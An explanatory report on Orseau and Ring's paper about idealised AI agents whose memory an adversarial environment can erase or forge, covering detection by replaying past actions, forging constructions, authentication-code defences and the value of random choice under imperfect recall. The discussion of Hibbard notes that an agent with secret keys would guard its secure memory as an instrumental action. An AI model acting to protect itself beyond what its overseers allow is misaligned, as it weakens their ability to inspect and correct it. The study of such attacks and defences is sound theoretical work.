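# Orseau and Ring on Intelligent Agents Whose Memory Can Be Altered

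## What did Orseau and Ring ask, and about what kind of agent?

*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* is a paper in the mathematical theory of artificial intelligence. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring presented it in Oxford in December 2012, at AGI 2012, the fifth conference on artificial general intelligence. They asked whether an agent, even one with infinite computing power, could notice if someone erased its true memory and replaced it with a plausible false one.

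Orseau taught at AgroParisTech in Paris, and Ring worked at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. The conference organisers accepted 34 of 80 submissions, according to the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), edited by Bach, Goertzel and Iklé. Orseau and Ring had two papers accepted and won the conference's Kurzweil Award for Best Idea.

The tampering Orseau and Ring had in mind could happen by accident, as with amnesia after a car crash, or be done by an adversary using hypnosis, suggestion, drugs or genetic modification. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that source code is easier to tamper with than a brain, and that future general AI systems would probably face a gigantic number of attempts to crack and modify them.

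### The assumption they dropped

Most earlier theory treated the agent and its environment, meaning everything the agent interacts with, as separate things that exchange messages. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter modelled them as two Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write on tapes. The machines share the tapes that carry messages, but each has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. Hutter's agent, AIXI, keeps its record of the past where the environment cannot reach it. In a later survey, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he wrote that AIXI stores the entire interaction history and has perfect memory.

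Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons. The game can put anything on the screen, but it has no direct access to the player's mind.

A real agent's memory is stored on a disk or in a brain, which is part of the world. Orseau and Ring therefore made the memory part of the environment, but they left the reasoning outside it, with no limit on time or storage. In this theory, the reasoning could hardly go inside the environment, because AIXI is uncomputable and every environment it considers is computable. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts it, the agent consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its surroundings.

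Because an agent of this kind has unlimited reasoning, any failure to notice a forgery can't be due to slow hardware or a poor algorithm. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau had defended incomputable agents on similar grounds. They argued that only such agents can guarantee finding the optimal strategy, and that this guarantee helps in working out what computable agents cannot do.

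### The standard model

At each time step t, the agent sends an action aₜ and the environment returns an observation oₜ. The full sequence of these pairs is the interaction history. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on the contents of its memory. In the standard model, the memory holds the interaction history.

The environment is a program, q, which Orseau and Ring assume is computable and deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same observations. This assumption is less restrictive than it may seem because, as Hutter notes, a noisy environment amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones. The agent can treat noise as uncertainty about which of them it faces.

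The agent does not know which program is its true environment. It starts with a large set of candidates and gives each a prior weight, w_q, between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to at most 1. For a universal agent, the candidates are all computable environments, and simpler ones get larger weights. In AIXI, a program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

A starting probability of this sort is a universal prior, an idea that goes back to Ray Solomonoff. In Hutter's explanation, coin flips supply the bits of a program for a universal computer, and the prior of a string is the probability that the output begins with that string. The idea is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a few words describe it, while a random string has no description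 much shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute K exactly, but one can approximate it from above.

A theorem justifies the use of Solomonoff's prior. If a computable rule generates a sequence, predictions made from the prior converge on the correct ones, and their total squared error over an infinite run stays below a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem assumes that the predictor sees the sequence unaltered.

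The agent learns by ruling out programs. A program is consistent with a history if, given the recorded actions, it returns exactly the recorded observations, and the agent drops it after a single mismatch. Orseau and Ring write ρ for the probability of a sequence of observations given the actions, and define it as the total weight of the programs consistent with that history. To get the probability of a particular next observation, the agent divides the weight of the programs that would still be consistent after it by the weight of those consistent now.

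To choose, the agent also needs a utility function u, which gives each history a number, normally between 0 and 1, and a horizon function γ, which weights successive time steps. The horizon weights must have a finite sum, or the value of an endless future could be infinite. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would do. With h for the history before step t, the value of an action is

V(h, aₜ) = Σ ρ(oₜ | h, aₜ) × [ γₜ · u(h aₜ oₜ) + max V(h aₜ oₜ, aₜ₊₁) ]

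where the sum runs over every possible observation oₜ and the maximum over every possible next action aₜ₊₁. In words: take each observation that might follow the action. Work out the utility of the history that would result, weighted for its time step, and add the value of the best action available from there. Then average over the observations, using the probabilities from the surviving programs. The V inside the brackets is the same formula one step later, so the calculation unfolds through the whole future. Looking that far ahead matters in a game such as chess, where the only reward may come with the final move and a player who cared only about the next reward would play very badly.

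The agent takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties alphabetically. Its memory therefore determines which action it takes, so its policy is deterministic. Under a stochastic policy, its memory would determine only the probability of each action.

"Optimal" here means that the agent maximizes the utility it expects under its prior. This doesn't guarantee that it will do well in its actual environment. Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey of the field, lists this result beside a later finding that a bad prior can make AIXI perform badly.

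### Three agents and one altered observation

Orseau and Ring study three universal agents that differ in their utility functions.

The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is the reward it reads from its latest observation, u = r(oₜ). AIXI is the best-known example of this kind of agent.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when the latest observation is the one that had the highest probability under ρ, and 0 otherwise, so it does best in a world it can predict.

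The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility u = −ρ(o₁…oₜ | a₁…aₜ), the negative of the total weight of the environments still consistent with its observations. It gains by ruling out as many candidate environments as it can, so it looks for observations it did not expect. These utilities are negative, outside the stated range of 0 to 1, but adding 1 to each would fix that without changing any choice. The definition suits deterministic worlds, but Orseau acknowledged in the MIRI interview that in a noisy world the agent may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever.

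A small invented example shows how much all three depend on the record. Let there be only three candidate environments, which ignore the agent's actions and output a 0 or a 1 at each step:

- X, with prior weight 1/2, always outputs 0.
- Y, with prior weight 1/4, alternates: 0, 1, 0, 1.
- Z, with prior weight 1/8, always outputs 1.

The true environment is Y. The first observation is 0, which rules out Z and leaves X and Y with a combined weight of 3/4. The agent now gives X a probability of 2/3 and Y 1/3. The second observation is 1, which rules out X and leaves only Y.

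If something changes the recorded 1 to a 0, the agent works from a record of 0, 0, which contradicts Y. The table shows what each agent would compute for the second step, where the observation is the reward.

| | True record: 0, 1 | Altered record: 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment still standing | Y | X |
| Weight still standing | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Utility, reinforcement-learning agent | 1 | 0 |
| Utility, prediction-seeking agent | 0 | 1 |
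| Utility, knowledge-seeking agent | −1/4 | −1/2 |

One false entry has removed the true environment, Y, from the agent's beliefs and left it certain of a wrong one, X. The prediction-seeking agent is even credited with a correct prediction, since the forged 0 matches its forecast. Later evidence cannot restore Y while the false entry stays in the record. At the fourth step Y outputs a 1, which rules out X too, so an agent with only these three candidates would have none left. A universal agent would still have some longer program that outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, and would switch to that.

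### The changed memory rule

In the standard model each new action and observation joins the end of the history, and nothing disturbs the earlier entries. Orseau and Ring replace this with a much looser rule. Write mₜ for the memory state at step t, meaning whatever the memory then holds. The memory starts empty, and after that

mₜ₊₁ = oₜ

The environment's output at one step becomes the agent's whole memory at the next. The agent now interprets that output as an entire history of actions and observations, rather than as a single symbol such as 0 or 1. The history's length need not match the number of steps that have passed. In the example, a memory of 0, 1 at step 3 could become 0, 0, 0 at step 4. It could also shrink to a single entry, or become a hundred entries about events that never happened.

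Orseau and Ring call what the agent finds in its memory the visible history. An environment that can write to this memory is a memory-modifying environment. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, takes such environments seriously because an agent that chooses by a formula like the one above has to keep its history somewhere, and an embedded agent keeps it in the environment. The standard model is the special case in which the environment copies the old memory faithfully and adds the latest pair.

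A visible history counts as true if, at every step, the memory holds exactly as many pairs as there have been interactions, and each memory reappears unchanged at the start of every later one. Any other visible history is counterfeit. Both conditions would still hold if an environment added one pair per step and never changed the old ones, but recorded an action the agent did not take. The paper's first proof treats a record with wrong actions as counterfeit, so the definition also needs to require that each newly recorded action is the one the agent took.

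Orseau and Ring hold the agent's code fixed so that they can study memory in isolation. The agent therefore uses the same value formula as before, with the visible history in place of the true one. In work from 2011, they had let the environment modify an agent's code. Their other paper at the Oxford conference, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), puts code, memory and computation all inside the world.

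Orseau and Ring begin with agents that are unaware their memory can be altered. These agents take the visible history for the truth, much as people seldom suspect that somebody has altered their memories. An unaware agent never looks for alterations, so Orseau and Ring first ask whether the record contains anything that could reveal one. They later turn to modification-aware agents, which they design to act well given that the memory may be false. By then they no longer require the memory to contain a history. It can be any data the environment can overwrite, and the agent no longer knows even how many steps have passed.

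Orseau and Ring support some of their results more firmly than others. They prove three theorems, two about what an agent can and cannot detect in its record and one comparing deterministic with stochastic policies. They also give three "statements", supported by "arguments" where a proof would have needed more formal machinery, a convention Ring and Orseau had also used in 2011. The statements concern how far an environment can fool each of the three named agents. The paper's most specific claims about those agents are therefore its least secure, since an argument of this kind may rest on a step that nobody has checked in full. For modification-aware agents, the paper offers only proposed definitions and a few worked examples.

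## Can an agent tell that its memory has been altered?

An agent can sometimes tell that its memory has been altered. If it is deterministic, it can work out what it would have done at each point in its recorded past and compare that with the recorded actions. If they differ, the record has been altered. This is Orseau and Ring's first theorem. Their later results concern how much tampering can go undetected by this check.

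### Replaying the past

To check its memory, the agent first works out the one action its policy would take with an empty memory. If the first recorded action is different, the record is false. If it matches, the agent adds the first recorded observation, works out what its policy would do next, and compares that with the second recorded action. It repeats this to the end of the record. A history that passes every step is policy-consistent.

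The check can also expose a changed observation. Suppose an agent driving a car turns back because it sees that a bridge is down, and the environment later changes that observation to an open bridge. The record now shows the agent turning back from an open bridge, which it would not have done under its policy. But the check detects a changed observation only if that change would have led to a different action later in the record.

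If the actions in the agent's history differ from those its policy would have chosen, the history is counterfeit, but a match doesn't prove that the history is genuine. The check also works only if the agent has had the same deterministic policy all along. If the environment could rewrite the agent's code, the agent would be judging its old actions by a policy it may not have had at the time.

Random policies cause a different difficulty, since they give only the probability of each action. An agent that goes left 90% of the time would have good reason to doubt a record in which it went right 100 times in a row, but it could not be certain. If it chose left and right with equal probability, every sequence of actions would be equally likely, so the check could not help it detect a change. Orseau and Ring leave both cases as open questions.

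### Fooling an agent that has no clock

Orseau and Ring's second theorem shows that, however complex an agent's behaviour, some environment can forge a long history for it. The environment in their proof needs no information about the agent's policy, because it lets the agent produce a genuine record and then erases the end of it.

The environment works in cycles of N steps, where N is greater than 2. Suppose N = 4 and the first four entries are a₁o₁, a₂o₂, a₃o₃, a₄o₄. Before the agent chooses again, the environment deletes the last two entries and changes o₂ to a different observation, o₂′. The agent's memory then contains only a₁o₁, a₂o₂′, and the agent continues from there. Over the next four steps the memory grows to six entries, and the environment cuts it back to four and changes the fourth observation. Each cycle takes four real steps, adds two entries to the memory and modifies it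 once, so after 40 real steps the agent remembers 20 and its memory has been modified 10 times.

Every recorded action is still the agent's own. It chose a₁ with an empty memory and a₂ knowing only a₁o₁, before o₂ arrived. The environment has erased a₃ and a₄, the actions that depended on o₂. When the agent chooses a new third action, it has o₂′ in its memory, so that action fits the changed observation.

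Orseau and Ring state the result as O(t) modifications by step t. That notation gives only an upper limit, but their construction shows that the number of modifications can grow in proportion to t.

Orseau and Ring also point out that such an environment can learn more about the agent than the agent knows it has revealed. In the example, the environment has received 40 actions, and the agent remembers 20 of them. The environment also has a record of how the agent reacts to both o₂ and o₂′, like an interrogator who can wipe a suspect's memory and ask the question differently.

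### Giving the agent a clock

An agent with a trustworthy watch could detect this trick, because it would know that 40 steps had passed but find only 20 entries. Orseau and Ring therefore consider watch-consistent histories, which have as many entries as real steps.

The environment's task is now much harder. At step 10 the agent must have nine entries in its memory, and the environment can observe the agent's reaction to only one set of nine. If the environment later changes an observation the agent has already acted on, it must fill in at least one action the agent would have taken, given a past that the agent never had. The environment's success therefore depends largely on how predictable the agent is.

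Orseau and Ring argue in Statement 1 that the prediction-seeking agent, which gains utility by predicting its next observation correctly, eventually becomes predictable itself. They imagine two environments, one that always returns 0 and one that always returns 1. Both are easy to learn, because a predictor that uses Solomonoff's prior makes at most K(x) errors on a deterministic binary sequence x, as Jan Leike notes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Orseau and Ring infer that after some step T, a program can compute the agent's actions in both environments.

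A memory-modifying environment can then contain a list of the agent's actions up to T in each of the two worlds, and the rule for its actions after that. Suppose T is 100. The environment returns zeros for 100 steps. At step 101 it gives the agent a record of 101 ones, at step 102 a record of 102 zeros, and it keeps alternating between the two forever. Each record has the right length and contains the actions the agent would have taken in the corresponding world, so the agent cannot detect the switch from it.

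The argument shows that such an environment exists but gives no method for finding T, which someone would need to build one. It also has a weak step, because the error bound applies to the agent's predictions, while Orseau and Ring need its actions to become computable too. They do not rule out that two actions both lead to almost certain predictions and that a tiny difference no program can compute decides between them at every step.

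In Statement 2, Orseau and Ring make the same claim about the reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises reward. They rely on Orseau's (2010) proof, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, that AIXI is suboptimal. According to Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, the key idea of that proof was that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Orseau and Ring argue that once it has stopped, it settles into computable behaviour in some environments, and that the switching trick then works as before.

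An agent that keeps exploring is not necessarily safer. Lattimore and Hutter found that an agent that performs optimally on average in the long run may explore forever, but less and less often. Orseau and Ring reply that in some environments its behaviour must still be computable most of the time. If the environment can also predict those times, it can limit its forgeries to them.

That condition may be hard to meet. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe an agent called BayesExp, which explores whenever the most information it could expect to gain exceeds a shrinking threshold. They show that a program can approximate this quantity with increasing accuracy but can't determine when its estimate is good enough. An environment might therefore be unable to predict when BayesExp will explore.

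Exploring at random would make prediction even harder. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. With a bounded horizon, its value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, including noisy ones. But because its policy is random, it could not prove that its memory had been forged by recomputing its past actions.

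### The knowledge-seeking agent

The knowledge-seeking agent gains by ruling out environments, so it has no reason to settle into a routine. As Orseau put it in his interview with MIRI, for this agent "exploration is exploitation". According to Statement 3, no environment can modify the agent's history infinitely many times while keeping that history both policy-consistent and watch-consistent.

Orseau and Ring argue by contradiction that no program can always predict the agent's next action. Suppose one could. Let q₁ be the true environment, and let q₂ be an environment that returns the same observations as q₁ when the agent acts as predicted, and different ones otherwise. The agent always acts as predicted, so it never sees a difference and never rules out q₂. But Orseau had proved that this agent converges, which he and Ring take to mean that it would eventually tell q₁ and q₂ apart. They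 conclude that an environment can't consistently predict the agent, so it can't supply the actions a forgery requires.

By this report's own analysis, the last step of Orseau and Ring's argument has a gap. Their contradiction rules out a program that predicts correctly at every step, but an environment needs correct predictions only when it forges, and it can choose when to forge. Suppose an agent's actions followed no pattern at odd-numbered steps but were always "left" at even-numbered ones. No program could predict the whole sequence, but an environment could still forge indefinitely by filling in only the even-numbered actions. Orseau and Ring allow for this possibility when they discuss reinforcement-learning agents that keep exploring, but not in this argument.

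Changing q₂ closes much of the gap. Let q₂ differ from q₁ only if the agent departs from the prediction at one of the moments the environment has picked. A single departure would rule out q₂, but if the predictions are always right, the agent never makes one. Ruling out q₂ gains the agent a fixed amount, equal to q₂'s prior weight. An agent whose value converges on the best possible can't pass up a fixed gain forever, so it must eventually depart from the prediction at one of the picked moments. Therefore, on any one continuing history, an environment can't pick an endless series of moments at which it reliably predicts the agent.

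This repair does not cover an environment that repeatedly switches to new false pasts. Such an environment might require only finitely many correct predictions on each history, and a result about the agent's long-run behaviour doesn't rule that out.

Orseau and Ring point out another way their argument could fail. The environment might apply a mechanical rule to the existing record, without predicting the agent, and get a false record that still passes the check. Their example, swapping every 0 and 1, fails because the agent's first action is always the same and the swap would change it. But they do not show that every such rule fails. An environment might leave all the actions alone and change only an observation that made no difference to what the agent did next. It would need some way of recognising such observations, and nobody has shown that this is impossible.

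*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proves the convergence result only for deterministic environments and a certain class of horizon functions. That is enough for Statement 3, which Orseau and Ring make only about deterministic environments, but a real agent's observations are usually noisy.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, later designed a version of the knowledge-seeking agent that doesn't mistake noise for information. They showed that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, an ability the argument about q₁ and q₂ requires. It seems better suited to resisting forgery in a noisy world, but Statement 3 would need a new argument there because q₁ and q₂ might produce the same observation by chance.

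### Encryption and secure memory

Orseau and Ring argue that an agent cannot rely on encrypting its history to stop an environment from writing a convincing false one, because the memory is inside the environment and the agent can affect it only by acting on the environment. Encryption could work, at best, where the environment lets the agent write to its own memory. The environment that always returns 0 does not allow this, and it records unencrypted zeros whatever the agent does.

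In the 2013 interview, Orseau thought it generally difficult for an agent to notice such modifications. He said that "security by obfuscation can only delay memory hackers", even when the memory is a natural brain.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard agreed that the position of an agent whose memory may be false "seems hopeless". But he thought it more realistic that the agent might have a small secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor change, and a larger vulnerable one. The agent could keep secret keys in the secure memory and use them to make message authentication codes for the contents of the vulnerable memory.

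To use such a code, the agent feeds a stretch of its history and the secret key into a fixed formula, which produces a short string called a tag, and stores the tag beside the history. When it later reads the history, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. Changing even one observation would almost certainly change the correct tag, and an environment without the key has no practical way to compute the new one. An ordinary checksum would not reveal the change, because the environment could alter the history and recompute the checksum.

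A key alone would not stop the environment from rewinding the agent's memory. The environment could save an early version of the history with its genuine tag and restore it later. The tag would still be valid, and the environment could then show the agent a different next observation, much as in the second theorem. To detect this, the agent would have to include the step number in what it tags and compare that number with a trustworthy clock. Even then, it would learn only that its memory was false and would not recover the true one.

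Engineers use similar methods to protect computer memory. *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (2016) describes Merkle trees, which protect a large memory with short digests called hashes. The lowest row of the tree holds a hash of each block of data, and each node above holds a hash of the two below it. The top hash therefore depends on every block, and an agent could keep only that hash in its secure memory. In one improved design, checking the memory slowed programs by only 1.8%, but the tree took up about a fifth as much space as the data.

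Computer scientists have also studied how small the secure part can be. *Quantum Online Memory Checking* (van Dam and Yuan, 2010) describes a checker that uses a small private memory to detect errors in a large unreliable one. For non-quantum checkers that must catch an error at once, the size of the private memory multiplied by the amount of data exchanged per request must grow at least in proportion to the size of the large memory. An agent with a small secure memory must therefore read or write more each time it checks the rest.

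Hibbard's proposal drops Orseau and Ring's assumption that the environment can change all of the agent's memory. Their trustworthy watch had already relaxed that assumption slightly, since a watch is a small record that the environment cannot change. The proposal also requires the agent to be able to write tags into its vulnerable memory, the ability Orseau and Ring said encryption would need.

Detecting tampering with an authentication code also depends on the environment not knowing the key. Orseau and Ring's results cover all computable environments, and for any key, some program contains it. Authentication codes protect against an adversary who has to guess the key, and van Dam and Yuan likewise assume an adversary with limited computing time.

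An agent that relied on secret keys would have reason to guard them whatever its goals were. Hibbard therefore counts protecting the secure memory as an instrumental action, which an agent takes because it helps with its other aims.

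## How should an agent act if its memory may be false?

Orseau and Ring's third theorem shows that an agent may do better by choosing its actions at random when it cannot verify its memory. They describe an environment in which every deterministic reinforcement-learning agent earns no reward in the long run, while an agent that acts at random does well.

### An environment that rewards inconsistency

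The environment sets the agent's memory to either o₀, which carries a reward of 0, or o₁, which carries a reward of 1. At steps 1 and 2, it sets the memory to o₀ whatever the agent does, and it stores the agent's action from step 2. From step 3 on, it sets the memory to o₀ if the agent's new action matches the stored one and to o₁ if it differs.

Suppose a deterministic agent goes left whenever its memory holds o₀. It goes left at step 2, and the environment stores "left". At step 3 and every later step, its memory again holds o₀, so it goes left, earns 0 and gets o₀ back. An agent that went right would fail too, since the environment would have stored "right".

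An agent that chooses uniformly at random among |A| actions repeats its second action with probability 1/|A| at each step and earns a reward the rest of the time, so its long-run average reward is 1 − 1/|A|. Orseau and Ring give the average as 1/|A|, which is the probability of earning no reward, and Hibbard repeats their figure in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The two figures agree only when there are two actions. The theorem holds either way because both are above zero, but the correction strengthens it. With ten actions, the random agent averages 0.9 rather than 0.1, and its advantage grows with the number of actions.

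An agent can do better than uniform choice here. Suppose it goes left 99% of the time when its memory holds o₀, and always goes right when it holds o₁. The environment has most likely stored "left". If so, the agent eventually goes right by chance, its memory changes to o₁, and from then on it goes right and earns a reward at every step. Averaged over many runs, its long-run reward is about 0.995. A deterministic agent that differs only in always going left at o₀ never reaches o₁ and never discovers that going right would earn a reward.

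The agent's choices have to be truly random. Software usually generates random numbers by applying a fixed formula to a stored seed. If the seed were in the agent's memory, the environment would restore it with the rest of the memory, and the formula would produce the same number each time.

A deterministic agent with a clock that could not be altered could go left at step 2 and right from step 3 on, and earn a reward every time. The theorem therefore depends on the agent not knowing how many steps have passed. An unaltered history would serve the same purpose as the clock, since it would be longer at step 3 than at step 2.

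Hibbard compares the theorem to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. A player always loses if the opponent can predict their choices, and wins half the time by choosing at random. But Orseau and Ring's environment only has to store one action and keep the agent from remembering it, which requires no skill at prediction.

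### Memoryless policies and the absent-minded driver

Orseau and Ring also cite earlier work by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) on agents that act on their current observation alone. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* describes an agent that moves between two states it cannot tell apart. In each state, one action earns an amount R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses R and leaves it where it is. The action that earns R in one state loses R in the other.

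An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin breaks even on average. R can be any size, so the gap between the two agents has no limit. In Orseau and Ring's environment, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 1, although they too call the deterministic agent "arbitrarily worse".

Alternating between the two actions does better still. At worst, the agent loses R once and then earns R at every step. Singh and colleagues excluded this policy because the agent would have to remember how much time had passed. So a clock would help their agent for the same reason it would help Orseau and Ring's.

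Economics has a comparable problem, though Orseau and Ring do not make the comparison. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a driver going home along a highway at night. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at each one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

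A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. If he decides by tossing a coin at each intersection, he averages 1.25. His best policy is to exit with probability 1/3, which gives him an average of 4/3.

Randomness helps because the driver has to use the same probability of continuing, p, at both intersections. His average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which peaks at p = 2/3. If he could tell the intersections apart, he would have a separate probability for each. The payoff would then change along a straight line as he varied either one, and a straight line is never higher in the middle than at both ends, so some deterministic plan would be at least as good as any random one. Piccione and Rubinstein, crediting an earlier result from 1957, prove in general that random choice can be strictly better only for a decision maker who may face the same situation twice without knowing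 it, which they call absentmindedness.

The driver must also make a new random choice each time. If he tossed a coin once at the start to decide between always exiting and never exiting, he would average only 0.5. In Orseau and Ring's environment, an agent that picked one deterministic policy at random and kept to it would earn 0, whichever policy it picked.

In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure the loss from forgetting by comparing the best payoff with and without perfect recall. If the driver remembered the first intersection, he could get 4, three times his best payoff without that memory. They prove that in problems with one decision maker, all such losses come from absentmindedness or from chance events outside the decision maker's control. Orseau and Ring's environment contains no chance events, so any such loss there comes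 from absentmindedness.

### Choosing a policy in advance

A modification-aware agent treats its memory as evidence about its situation rather than as a record of the past. Like the driver at an intersection, it may be in any situation that would produce this memory. A false memory can still be useful evidence if some environments are more likely than others to produce it.

Orseau and Ring's first definition of the best such agent compares whole policies before the first step. They now allow the environment, ν, to be stochastic. Write h for the true history before step t, which only the environment knows, and m for the agent's current memory. The value of following a policy π in ν from that point is

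V(π, ν, h) = Σ π(a | m) Σ ν(o | h, a) × [ γₜ · u(o) + V(π, ν, hao) ]

The first sum is over the agent's actions, each weighted by the probability that the policy chooses it. The second is over the environment's outputs, each of which becomes the agent's next memory. The standard formula takes the maximum over actions at every future step, but this one doesn't because the policy stays fixed. The agent calculates each policy's value in every environment, starting from an empty memory, then averages those values using its prior over environments and adopts the policy with the highest average.

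Theorem 3 shows that random choice does best in one environment. Orseau and Ring conclude that this optimal agent cannot be deterministic, but that doesn't follow, because the agent averages over all environments and a deterministic policy might still have the highest average. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which an absentminded decision maker's best plan involves no randomness. The theorem does justify including stochastic policies in the search.

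Finding the best policy is hard for an agent with limited computing power. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, show that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. This holds even if the agent faces the same situation each time and makes at most three moves. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested several methods on 61 problems. A commercial program that guarantees the best answer solved only tiny ones. Regret matching, a family of methods used in poker programs, worked on much larger problems, but it looks for policies that no small change would improve, which may not be the best. Orseau and Ring's idealised agent avoids this difficulty because it has unlimited computing power.

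Orseau and Ring call their definition "not very informative" because it gives no probability to the agent's current memory. But an agent that adopts a policy in advance does not need that probability. It looks up what the policy prescribes for that memory, just as the driver who has decided to exit with probability 1/3 does not need to work out where he is. An agent does need the probability when it has no policy ready and must choose an action based on the memory it finds.

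### Choosing on the spot

To choose an action now, the agent has to predict what it will do at the next step, when it will have a new memory and will not know what came before. At that step, it will have to consider every memory it might previously have had and what it would have done with each, including the choice it is trying to make now. Orseau and Ring describe this as an infinite regress in which the agent knows neither its past nor its future and has to work out each from the other. AIXI avoids the regress because it knows its past.

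The driver's reasoning can become circular in the same way. Suppose he plans never to exit. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth 2 on average and continuing is worth 1. But if exiting is the sensible choice, he would have exited at the first intersection. He must therefore be at the first one now, where exiting is worth 0, so he should continue.

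Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. A driver who exits with probability 1/3 reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so when he reaches an intersection, he assigns probability 3/5 to it being the first. If he then recalculates the best exit probability from there on, he gets 2/3 instead of 1/3. The only exit probability that this recalculation leaves unchanged is 5/9. Judged in advance, its expected payoff is about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he would expect from exiting with probability 1/3.

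Piccione and Rubinstein also offer a solution. The driver can treat his policy at any other intersection as fixed and reconsider only his present action. If he exits with probability 1/3 elsewhere, exiting and continuing now are both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to change his plan. They prove that, with this method, he never has a reason to change a policy that is best in advance. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that the example is a paradox, although they agree that planning and acting involve different considerations.

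A modification-aware agent could likewise hold its policy fixed at all other steps and check its current action against that policy. Orseau and Ring instead try to avoid the regress by estimating each environment's probability without predicting the agent's own choices.

### The probability of a memory state

Orseau and Ring first guess that a memory state m has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵐ⁾, where K(m) is the complexity of m, so simple memories are more probable than complex ones. If no possible memory is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most 1. But the agent cannot work out from this guess which environment produced its memory, which it needs to know to choose an action.

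Orseau and Ring therefore begin with a passive agent, which takes no actions and faces an environment that simply outputs one memory state after another. Its probability for m is

P(m) = Σ w_q × (1/Γ) × Σ γₜ

where the first sum runs over environments q, the second runs over the steps t at which q outputs m, and Γ is the total of all the time weights. Each environment gets credit every time it produces the memory, with more credit for early steps. The agent can calculate this without knowing what step it is at.

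Suppose the time weights are 2⁻ᵗ starting from t = 1, so they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and add up to 1. An environment that always outputs m gives m a probability of 1. An environment that lists every possible memory once, and reaches m at step 3, gives m a probability of 1/8. If the two environments had equal priors, the agent would now consider the first eight times as probable as the second.

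The timing of m affects its probability more than it should. An environment that outputs m at every odd-numbered step gives it a probability of 2/3, while one that outputs it at every even-numbered step gives it 1/3, although both output it half the time. The steps cannot all have equal weight, because the weights must have a finite sum. Orseau and Ring suggest that 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵗ⁾, a discount Hutter had proposed, comes as close as possible to weighting all steps equally. It still gives a round-numbered step, such as the millionth, more weight than most of its neighbours, because a round number has a shorter description.

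The two discounts can differ enormously. An environment that lists all strings of 0s and 1s in order of length reaches the 20-bit strings only after a million steps. With weights of 2⁻ᵗ, the environment would give each of these strings a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the agent would effectively rule out that environment.

With Hutter's discount, the formula gives roughly the same result as the first guess. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, studied a related case, a mind that knows its present state but not its position in a sequence of states. He gave simple positions more weight and found that the probability of a state equals its universal prior, up to a constant factor. This holds because a program for the sequence and a program for the position can be joined into one program that outputs the state. Applied to the passive agent,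 the same reasoning gives m a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵐ⁾. The longer formula is still useful because it shows how much each environment contributes to that total.

### Adding the agent's actions

When the agent can act, whether an environment produces m depends on what the agent has done. Orseau and Ring deal with this by considering every possible sequence of actions and giving all sequences of the same length equal weight. With |A| actions there are |A|ᵗ sequences of length t, so the formula becomes

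P(m) = Σ w_q × γₜ / (Γ × |A|ᵗ)

where the sum runs over every combination of environment, step and action sequence that results in m.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with three environments and two actions, 0 and 1. The copycat environment fills the memory with the actions the agent has taken so far. The static environment outputs the same memory whatever the agent does. The print-ones environment outputs a string of t ones at step t. The table shows the results of their formulas for two 1,000-bit memories, with time weights of 2⁻ᵗ. Here c and d are the priors of the copycat and print-ones environments, both of which have short programs.

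| | Random string | String of ones |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat | c × 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | c × 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ |
| Static | about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 2⁻ᴷ⁽¹⁰⁰⁰⁾ |
| Print-ones | 0 | d × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |

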